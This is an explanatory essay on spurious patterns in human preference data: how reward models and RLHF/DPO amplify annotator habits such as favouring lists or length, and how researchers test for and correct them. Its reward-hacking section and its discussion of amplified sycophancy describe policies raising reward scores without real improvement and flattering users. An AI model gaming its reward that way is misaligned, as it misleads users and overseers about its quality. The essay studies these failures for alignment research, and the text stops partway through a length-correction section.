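# Should spurious patterns be removed from human preference data before alignment training?

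## How preference data train a model, and what it means to remove a pattern

A large language model trained only to predict text from the internet, one fragment at a time, often fails to do what its user asks. Developers correct much of this with preference data. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. Training on many thousands of these records makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people pick.

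A pattern in preference data is a feature of responses that predicts, across many comparisons, which response people pick. For example, people often pick longer responses over shorter ones. Some patterns reflect what people want. A spurious pattern predicts people's picks but should not guide the trained model. Researchers have several tests for deciding which patterns are spurious, and the results don't always agree. A developer who finds a spurious pattern can remove it from the data, or leave the data alone and correct for it later. How either choice affects the finished model depends on how people's picks are used in training.

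### From a comparison to a score

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. One mentions heart health, bones and mood in a plain sentence, and the other gives the same benefits as a numbered list. Suppose a labeller picks the list.

About 40 contractors made choices of this kind for OpenAI's InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so many of the labels would have been different if another contractor had chosen them.

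A reward model turns the choices into scores. It is a language model with a modified final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually tie these numbers to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, and the probability depends only on their difference. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

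The formula also converts a win rate into a difference in scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the training data for several strong open reward models. When only one response had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. This rate corresponds to a lead of $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64. If the responses differed in nothing else, a reward model would fit these labels best by scoring the structured response about 0.64 above the other.

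Training finds that gap by minimising a loss, $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function in the formula above, $r_w$ is the winner's score and $r_l$ is the loser's. With equal scores, the loss is 0.69 on every pair. A gap of 0.64 in favour of lists lowers the loss to 0.42 on each pair the list won and raises it to 1.06 on each pair it lost. When lists win 65.5% of pairs, this gap gives the lowest average loss.

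### From a score to a policy

The reward model then takes the labellers' place. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model in training, known as the policy, writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

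$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$ over prompts $x$ and its responses $y$. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

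Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward score, without changing the policy's weights.

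### Why any feature common among winners can earn reward

A label records which response won but not why. The labeller may have chosen the exercise list because it was easier to skim, or out of a habit of choosing whatever looks tidy. In a less controlled pair, the list might have contained better facts. The label would be the same in each case. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a reward model can predict the winner accurately without giving any insight into the reason, and that it can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices. But the feature must differ between the two responses in at least some pairs. If both responses in every pair were lists, the labels would hold no information about whether people prefer lists.

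Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out the mechanism for a simplified version of DPO. They describe each response by its core features, which make it better, and its spurious features. In this setting, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. At the first training step, each feature's weight changes in proportion to the average difference in that feature, so any feature that is more common among winners gains weight, whether it is correctness or numbered lists.

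A model can also learn to rely on a spurious feature through what Moya and colleagues call leakage. When a spurious feature often occurs with a core feature, some of the weight that belongs to the core feature can end up on the spurious one, even if the spurious feature is no more common among winners than among losers. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes neither problem, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same patterns. The derivation assumes small score differences and a very simple policy, but Moya and colleagues report the same qualitative behaviour in neural networks and evidence of it in large language models.

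### How a slight tilt becomes a strong habit

Annotators in the Skywork sample still chose the unstructured answer about a third of the time. A policy trained on their choices may almost never write one. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the policy's probability for a response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A reward lead of 0.64 therefore multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.64/\beta}$. The table shows the result for two starting models, one that answers with a list half the time and one that does so a fifth of the time, assuming the answers are otherwise equal.

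| Drift penalty β | Lists after training, from 50% | Lists after training, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99% |

With $\beta = 1$ and an even start, the policy reproduces the annotators' own rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes prose about once in 600 answers. Developers do use penalties that small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a coefficient of 0.001 and says the penalty probably had very little influence on most of the training. Reward scales differ between projects, so these coefficients are not strictly comparable. Real training runs also usually stop short of the exact solution, but the direction of the effect is the same.

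Best-of-N sampling also amplifies a preference for lists, by selecting among the model's answers. If half of the model's answers are lists and the candidates are otherwise equal, a reward model that favors lists picks a list from four candidates unless all four are prose, so 15 in 16 of the selected answers are lists.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for both methods. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimization.) Optimization makes a trait more frequent exactly when the trait is overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses. The size of the shift also depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait's starting frequency, so optimization can't amplify a trait the model never shows. Under strong optimization, a trait that earns less reward on average can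 still spread if a few responses showing it score extremely high.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every response with a list from a preference data set, trained a reward model on the rest, and gave it pairs of answers that were identical except for the list. It scored the list version higher 51% of the time, close to chance. They then mixed in pairs in which the list version always won. The rate rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. Policies trained with such reward models used more lists and bold text than before, and the increase was larger for methods that keep generating and scoring new responses during training. The added pairs were unusually clean, with one visible difference and a consistent label, so a reward model would probably learn a natural bias of the same size more slowly.

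*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds that raters also favor typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns high probability. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to give the more typical response a higher helpfulness score. The estimated weight of typicality in the reward, α, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. According to the paper's derivation, training raises the starting model's probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which is 6.7 when α is 0.57 and β is 0.1. If the starting model told one joke twice as often as another, equally good joke, the trained model would tell it about 100 times as often. This ratio is an illustration, not a forecast, because α was estimated from probabilities per word fragment and from one particular rating scale.

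OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from a deployed product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the data sets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, and OpenAI suspects that it spread further when model-written answers were reused as training data. The reward was purpose-built, not learned from people's votes, so the case is evidence of how training amplifies a pattern but provides little evidence about annotators.

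### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward score without getting better at what developers meant the score to measure. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. This condition is very demanding. Across all policies that may choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet it only if one of them is constant. Removing a spurious pattern therefore closes one route to hacking but cannot be expected to close them all.

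Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized policies against them. As optimization continued, the policies' scores from the large model rose and then fell, while their scores from the smaller models kept rising. In their setup, the drift penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited the damage but didn't give a better result for the same amount of drift.

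Adding data helps, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the drift that developers allow. Past a certain point, more drift improves performance only if the number of comparisons grows exponentially with it. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same deterioration in DPO and related methods, and correcting for length in the training objective did not fix it.

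### What removing a pattern means

Removing a pattern from preference data means changing the data until the feature no longer predicts the label, though the feature itself can stay in the responses. For example, at the Skywork rate, lists would win 655 of 1,000 pairs in which only one response is a list. Developers have five broad options, and only the first three change the data.

- They can delete or resample pairs, which is known as balancing. Dropping 310 of the lists' wins leaves 345 on each side, but whatever else those 310 comparisons could have taught goes with them.
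- They can relabel, swapping winner and loser in selected pairs. Here 155 swaps produce an even 500 to 500, and 155 records now contradict the people who made them.
- They can add pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues add edited pairs, which differ as far as possible in one feature only, and mark the response with the unwanted feature as the loser; 310 of these would even out the count. Moya and colleagues add ties, pairs of equally good responses in which either one is marked as the winner equally often.
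- They can change the training loss. Zhang and colleagues train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalise any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting.
- They can correct the reward afterwards, for instance by subtracting 0.64 from the score of every list before the policy trains on it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps agreement with users' false beliefs from rising above its level in the starting model.

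Even deleting every example of a pattern may not make a model neutral toward it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data with no bold text. It still scored the bold version of an answer higher 57.5% of the time, and a policy trained on its scores used more bold text than the starting model had.

Balancing the pairs can also overcorrect. Suppose that responses with lists tend to be more accurate, and that a developer resamples the pairs until lists win exactly half of them. Their accuracy should make lists win more than half, so in the equations of Moya and colleagues, the best fit to the balanced data gives lists a negative weight. A model trained on these pairs would learn to avoid lists.

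## How researchers decide that a pattern is spurious

Labels don't record why a response won, so a developer who finds a pattern, such as a preference for lists, needs a rule for deciding whether it is spurious.

Researchers use four main tests. Most come from earlier work on classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. The table applies each test to three features that could all predict which answer annotators prefer in the same data set: correct facts, lists that add nothing but that annotators favor out of habit, and length, in cases where longer answers contain more detail.

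| Test | A feature is spurious if... | Correct facts | Lists picked out of habit | Length that comes with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | it predicts the label by itself | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Invariance | changing it alone leaves people's choices the same | Not spurious | Not spurious | Spurious if annotators ignore padding |
| Conditional independence | the true reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and the other features | Not spurious | Spurious | Spurious only if detail is one of the other features |
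| Stipulation | the developer names it as unwanted | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |

### Correlation

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, study tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They assume that no single feature of a text should carry any information about the right category, so they count every correlation between a single feature and a category as spurious. In their example, the word "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences.

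They detect these correlations with a standard statistic:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of examples with the feature that have a given label, $p_0$ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative, and $n$ is the number of examples with the feature. For lists in preference data, $p_0$ is 0.5. The Skywork win rate of 65.5% would give a $z$ of 9.8 over 1,000 pairs, far more than chance would produce. A feature that wins 52% of 1,000 pairs gives a $z$ of only 1.3, which could easily be chance, but the same rate over 100,000 pairs gives 12.6. The test therefore detects weaker patterns in larger data sets. When Gardner and colleagues checked all 28,000 words in a well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words most strongly tied to one of the three labels were "for" and "to".

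In preference data, this test gives the wrong result for the features that matter most. Correct answers ought to win more often than incorrect ones, and a data set in which they won exactly half their pairs would do little to train a reward model to favour them. Gardner and colleagues make no claim about preference data. They concede that the correlation with "amazing" is useful to anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, and that what counts as a simple feature is a somewhat arbitrary choice. The test can also miss spurious features, because under the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, a feature can gain weight without being more common among winners.

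Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing removes either too little or too much. A model can still exploit pairs of words after developers balance single words, but balancing pairs as well may destroy what the model was supposed to learn. They illustrate this with the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the output by itself, so the four possible cases are already balanced, and a model can learn the rule from both inputs together. To balance the pairs, a developer would have to add each case again with the opposite output, which would leave the model nothing to learn.

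They also argue that people rely on defaults when context is missing. In 2022, the sensible answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, although a question about 2019 or about the television series *The West Wing* called for a different name. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would have no default. The same issue arises with preference data, because many prompts leave out who is asking and how much they want to read. A model still has to choose a length and format, and people's usual choices are evidence about a good default. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing some features helps models generalise, but they object to the aim of removing every correlation.

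### Invariance

Another approach is to change one thing and see whether the judgment changes. If someone replaces "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review, a model's estimate of the reviewer's mood should stay the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to an attribute $Z$ if

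$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. This is a requirement on the model. Moya and colleagues, whose theorem about ties comes up later, make the corresponding assumption about people: human preferences stay the same when someone changes the spurious features and keeps the core features fixed.

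A feature's correlation with a label does not show whether changing the feature would change the label. Eisenstein (2022) demonstrates this in *Informativeness and Invariance* with invented restaurant reviews. Suppose that 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The food predicts the reviewer's opinion, but swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a review doesn't change that opinion. Now suppose that reviewers write "was delicious", "was disappointing", "wasn't delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often. "Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear in as many negative reviews as positive ones, so neither predicts the opinion by itself, but changing either word reverses the meaning. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features like the type of food, which predict the label but can be changed without affecting it. Researchers need knowledge of the subject to find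 these features, and Eisenstein argues that "spurious" can't be meaningfully defined without it.

Some features matter only in combination with others, so invariance is the wrong standard for them. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes each feature by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. In a film review, the director's name scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it but shouldn't rely on it alone. When Joshi and colleagues removed features of this kind from a model's internal representation, its performance fell significantly. Length may also be necessary without being sufficient, since a tutorial needs more than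 two sentences but padding doesn't make a bad answer good.

The test also goes wrong when annotators have bad habits. If they pick answers with lists without much thought, adding a list changes their choice. Their preference is then not invariant to lists, so the test counts lists as something they want.

Invariance is also hard to check, because a data set contains only one version of each response and doesn't show how people would have judged another version. Veitch and colleagues derive measurable statistical signs of invariance, but the right sign depends on how the data came about, and enforcing the wrong one can throw away useful information. Some cases remain a matter of judgment. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed product review, which other shoppers then find more helpful. Enthusiasm really does affect helpfulness in this case, and Veitch and colleagues leave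 the analyst to decide whether a model may use enthusiasm to predict helpfulness.

### Conditional independence

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, base their definition on the true reward, meaning how good a response really is, instead of on annotators' choices. They start with a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, politeness and hedging. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if knowing it makes no difference to the expected true reward $R$ once the prompt $x$ and all the other features are known:

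$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_{-i}, \phi_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_{-i}\big]$$

Here $\phi_{-i}$ stands for all the listed features except $\phi_i$. To test length, a researcher would collect answers to the same prompt that match in politeness, hedging and the other listed features, and check whether the longer ones are better on average. A labeler's habit of picking lists no longer affects the result, because it changes the labels but not the true reward.

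Length will often count as relevant under this definition. Longer answers can be better because they are more comprehensive, but they also tend to contain more hedging, flattery and padding. If longer answers are better on average after the researcher holds the other listed features equal, then length as a whole counts as relevant, including the padding, because the definition can't separate the useful part of a feature from the useless part. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and call their classification conservative, since it labels too few features spurious rather than too many.

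Whether a pattern is judged spurious also depends on which features the researcher lists. Suppose that only detail makes answers better, and that longer answers usually contain more of it. If the list includes only length and politeness, longer answers tend to be better than equally polite shorter ones, so length counts as relevant. If the researcher adds detail to the list, length makes no difference among equally detailed answers, so it counts as spurious, even though the responses have not changed.

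An opposite error occurs when features can't vary separately. If detail and length always rise and fall together, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both count as spurious even though one of them makes the answers good. Lamparth and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that for almost every response there is another that differs in only one listed feature. They admit that this assumption is fragile, since a very short answer has room for only a few exclamation marks.

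Finally, the classification holds only for a particular collection of responses and the people who labeled them. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Findeis and colleagues on two sets of human choices between chatbot answers. In the relevant part of one set, called PRISM, the rule "prefer the neutral answer to the informative one" matched 58.0% of people's choices. In the other, from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, it matched 40.8%, so people there tended to choose the informative answer.

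### Stipulation

A developer can also decide in advance which features the model should learn. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this for 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. They chose two "target" features that the data should teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features that a model might pick up by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked the features present in each text, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the score from an open reward model. Before training on these comparisons, the model scored a harmless text 0.85 points below a harmful one with the same other features. After training, it scored the harmless text 2.09 points above the harmful one. The bonus for eloquence, a spoiler, fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

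The two targets did not include refusals, breaches of privacy or sexually explicit content, although all three bear on harmlessness. Revel and colleagues call the ability to refuse a desirable trait. They used the categories only for measurement, but a developer who balanced the data to remove the effect of all 17 spoilers would also remove some of the evidence from which a model learns to be harmless.

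*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a developer names one unwanted attribute, such as length. The method is meant to keep only the underlying factors that are statistically independent of that attribute. If detailed answers tend to be longer, detail is not independent of length, so the method would discard it too. The paper also analyses a version in which the developer names nothing and the method keeps only the factors that every annotator uses. This version requires that annotators have no bias in common. If all of them favoured lists out of habit, their choices would provide no way to distinguish lists from a core feature.

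The other tests often rest on stipulation too. Moya and colleagues give the example of annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses when the content is equally good. These annotators violate the invariance assumption if "preferences" means their choices. The assumption can hold only if "preferences" means what responses are really worth to people, and the paper's equations do give spurious features no weight in that true value. Moya and colleagues call these features spurious "by design" because the features should not determine what the policy does, not because annotators ignore them. This is a modeling decision, possibly a good one, rather than a finding about annotators. Lamparth and colleagues similarly say that, under their own definition, anyone who targets a feature for removal declares it spurious, whether or not preference data could identify it as such.

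### Why comparisons alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of detail and length, and in the training data a response with one more unit of detail is always one unit longer. The scores of two such responses then differ by the sum of the two weights, and only that sum can be estimated from the labels. The table shows four ways to divide a total weight of 1 between detail and length.

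| Weight on detail | Weight on length | Lead from one more unit of both | Lead from two units of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −4 |

All four reward models give the longer, more detailed response a 73% chance of winning, so they fit the labels equally well. Their predictions differ only for padded responses, which never occurred in the data. But a policy in training can write such responses, and will learn to do so if the reward model scores them higher. With equal scales and weights that start at zero, gradient descent would produce the even split. This result comes from the training algorithm, not from anything the annotators did.

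Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state that to separate the effects of several features, researchers need data in which every combination of them has some chance of appearing. They point out that complete answers usually need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. When two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, researchers can still separate their effects, but doing so takes more data. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 makes the variance of each estimated weight about 5 times as large as for unrelated features, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it about 50 times as large. Revel and colleagues dropped any feature from their regression if the other features inflated the variance of its weight more than fivefold.

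Raters can cause a similar problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer those answers because of their medical training. If users rate answers to their own prompts, a reward model may learn that jargon improves medical answers in general, even though few laypeople rated such answers. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the link between raters' expertise and the prompts they rate.

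Researchers also can't determine a reward's absolute level from comparisons, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the differences between scores. This ambiguity is relatively harmless, since training produces the same policy either way.

### Preferences and biases

Even if a developer knew which response each person would pick from every possible pair, including pairs that separate detail from length, they still wouldn't know whether people choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine this.

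Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every mistake and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. Their first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour in question.

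An annotator who always picks lists might like lists and choose accordingly, be indifferent to them and pick them out of habit, or dislike them and reliably choose the opposite of what they want. The last explanation is absurd, but it is consistent with the labels.

One would normally rule out a bad explanation of someone's behaviour by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Flipping two signs in the program turns a sensible explanation into its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and always errs, so the two are about equally simple. Other bad explanations are among the simplest of all, such as that the person wants nothing and merely acts out the behaviour. A realistic explanation, by contrast, has to specify each bias and its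 size. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and can't get these from observation.

One reply is that this argument would also make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists divide what they observe into the laws of nature and the starting conditions, but a description of about the same length could put the entire history of the universe into the starting conditions and add laws that do nothing. The complexity of a realistic explanation also doesn't show that a simpler one exists, because complicated behaviour may have no shorter explanation. Armstrong and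 Mindermann offer this part of their case as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. The reply is weaker against the reversed explanation, which remains about as simple as the sensible one. The analogy with physics is also limited, because physicists can predict events without settling how to divide laws from starting conditions, while a developer who wants to remove a bias and keep a preference has to separate the two.

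Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, writes that the result matters but is not a form of radical scepticism. In an optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let an algorithm make sense of psychology papers and other human writing, and work out the remaining biases and preferences from those texts. In a pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled that the examples don't generalise. Armstrong's example is anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later judgment, which is formally very close to a taste. A fondness for lists seems similar, since "likes tidy answers" and "is biased towards tidy answers" describe almost the same behaviour.

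In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences, and such a difference can expose a bias. Martin accepts that this method would still need some assumptions, though perhaps fewer. For many features of responses, the necessary assumption is mild. Almost everyone would agree that people want true answers more than false ones that look the same. Assumptions about formatting or tone are much harder to agree on.

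### Evidence beyond the original labels

Researchers can edit responses to separate features that normally occur together. For example, they can lengthen a response without adding detail, or add detail without changing the length, and then ask annotators to choose between the original and the edited version. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions like these to make up for the limits of opportunistically collected data.

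It is difficult to edit a text so that only one feature changes, though. Joshi and colleagues tested whether a model relied on shared words when it judged whether one sentence follows from another. They used pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, but in which the second did not follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs in ordinary data and 56.2% of those in a purpose-built test set. The purpose-built pairs also contained grammar that was rare in training, so shared words may explain only part of the difference. Similarly, lengthening an answer without adding detail may make it clumsier, and annotators may react to the clumsiness. Even a perfect edit shows only what influences annotators. If they still choose the padded version, the developer has to decide whether to follow their preference.

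Annotators' stated reasons can help researchers decide whether a pattern is spurious. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using the same rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews showed that they differed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks, so a developer who averaged the ratings to remove noise would have lost real professional positions. Stated reasons are less useful for detecting habits, because people often overlook their own biases. Participants in the social security experiment, for example, are unlikely to have named the digits as their reason for paying more.

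Researchers can also ask annotators to reflect on a pattern in their choices. They might tell annotators that they picked the list in eight pairs out of ten, show them the pairs again, and ask whether they stand by their choices. If they do, the developer has a reason to keep the pattern. But these judgments can be unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which answers to a decision problem were rational after the experimenters argued for one of them. The order of questions can also affect how people assess their own values, so researchers would need to vary the order and the arguments to see whether a judgment holds.

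Developers can judge a response by later outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion of it. They can run the code, check the facts, or test whether people remember more from a list than from the same points in prose. These outcomes are a rough substitute for the true reward in the conditional independence test. They work better for a program, which can be tested, than for a letter of condolence, which has no comparable result. Developers also have to choose which outcome to measure, and if they choose how often users come back, flattery may look like a core feature.

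## Response length: a pattern whose meaning depends on the prompt

Someone who asks how inflation works may want several paragraphs, while someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants a number. Preference data contain both kinds of prompt, so a length correction that suits one kind can do harm on the other. Most corrections researchers have tried treat all prompts alike.

### How much of the reward was length

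Early open-source projects that used RLHF to make models more helpful repeatedly produced models that wrote longer answers. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement came from length alone. They trained reward models and policies on three data sets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. In Stack, upvotes determine which answer to a technical question is preferred. RLCD contains better and worse replies that a language model was instructed to write.

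On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. To isolate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers from before and after training by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so about 98% of the gain came from longer answers. The share was about 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack.

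They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and gave the highest score to answers near a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained with the real reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judges may also have preferred longer answers, which would inflate both sets of figures, but length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues also note that the longer answers were often more informative, and that people may legitimately prefer them. Their results show that most of the reward in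 two of the three settings came from length, but not how much of that reward was justified.

Longer answers won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Length was easy to learn from labels that were otherwise hard to predict. Singhal and colleagues found that the model made little progress on most training pairs. The longer answer had usually won in the pairs it confidently ranked correctly, and the shorter answer had usually won in the pairs it confidently got wrong.

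### Balancing by length

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward longer responses by balancing the preference data. For example, if the preferred response was about 20 tokens longer than the rejected one in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they deleted 100 of the 300 pairs at random. They did the same for every other size of difference.

On WebGPT, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1% and the correlation hardly changed.

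A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret here because the held-out labels favor longer answers, just as the training labels do. A reward model that stops using length will usually agree less with the held-out labels, even if annotators picked longer answers purely out of habit. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would be three percentage points more accurate than using the balanced reward model.

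The policies are more informative, and their results are mixed. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per response, compared with 257 for the standard policy, and the judges preferred it 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the policy trained with the balanced reward model only 44% of the time. Singhal and colleagues didn't train a policy on the balanced WebGPT data because the reward model's accuracy was so close to chance.

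Adding pairs instead of deleting them had some success. In each added pair, an answer that lost its original comparison is labeled as better than a good answer to a different question, so the label depends on relevance rather than style. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length, to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

### Letting the prompt set the weight

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that length corrections lose accuracy because they suppress length on every prompt. They distinguish length-sensitive prompts, such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, from length-neutral ones, such as a question about what makes garlic taste sharp. Using WebGPT and Vicuna-7B, an open language model, they compared an ordinary reward model with three corrected ones, one of which used balanced data, as Singhal and colleagues had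 done.

The second was ODIN, a two-headed reward model from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024). It works like the two-output model that Zhang and colleagues use against formatting bias, but with a length score in place of the format score. Training fits the sum of the quality and length scores to the label and ties the length score to the number of tokens. The policy then learns from the quality score alone.

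In the original tests, on a different data set, this brought the correlation between the quality score and length to −0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the corrected model still seems to have chosen the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for the annotators. This estimate follows from the model's accuracy, which was 82.4% on pairs that the longer response had won and 45.4% on pairs that the shorter one had won. A correlation across responses to many different prompts can be close to zero even when the model favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

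The third correction is Bu and colleagues' own adaptive model, which adds the length score back in an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_\ell(x,y)$$

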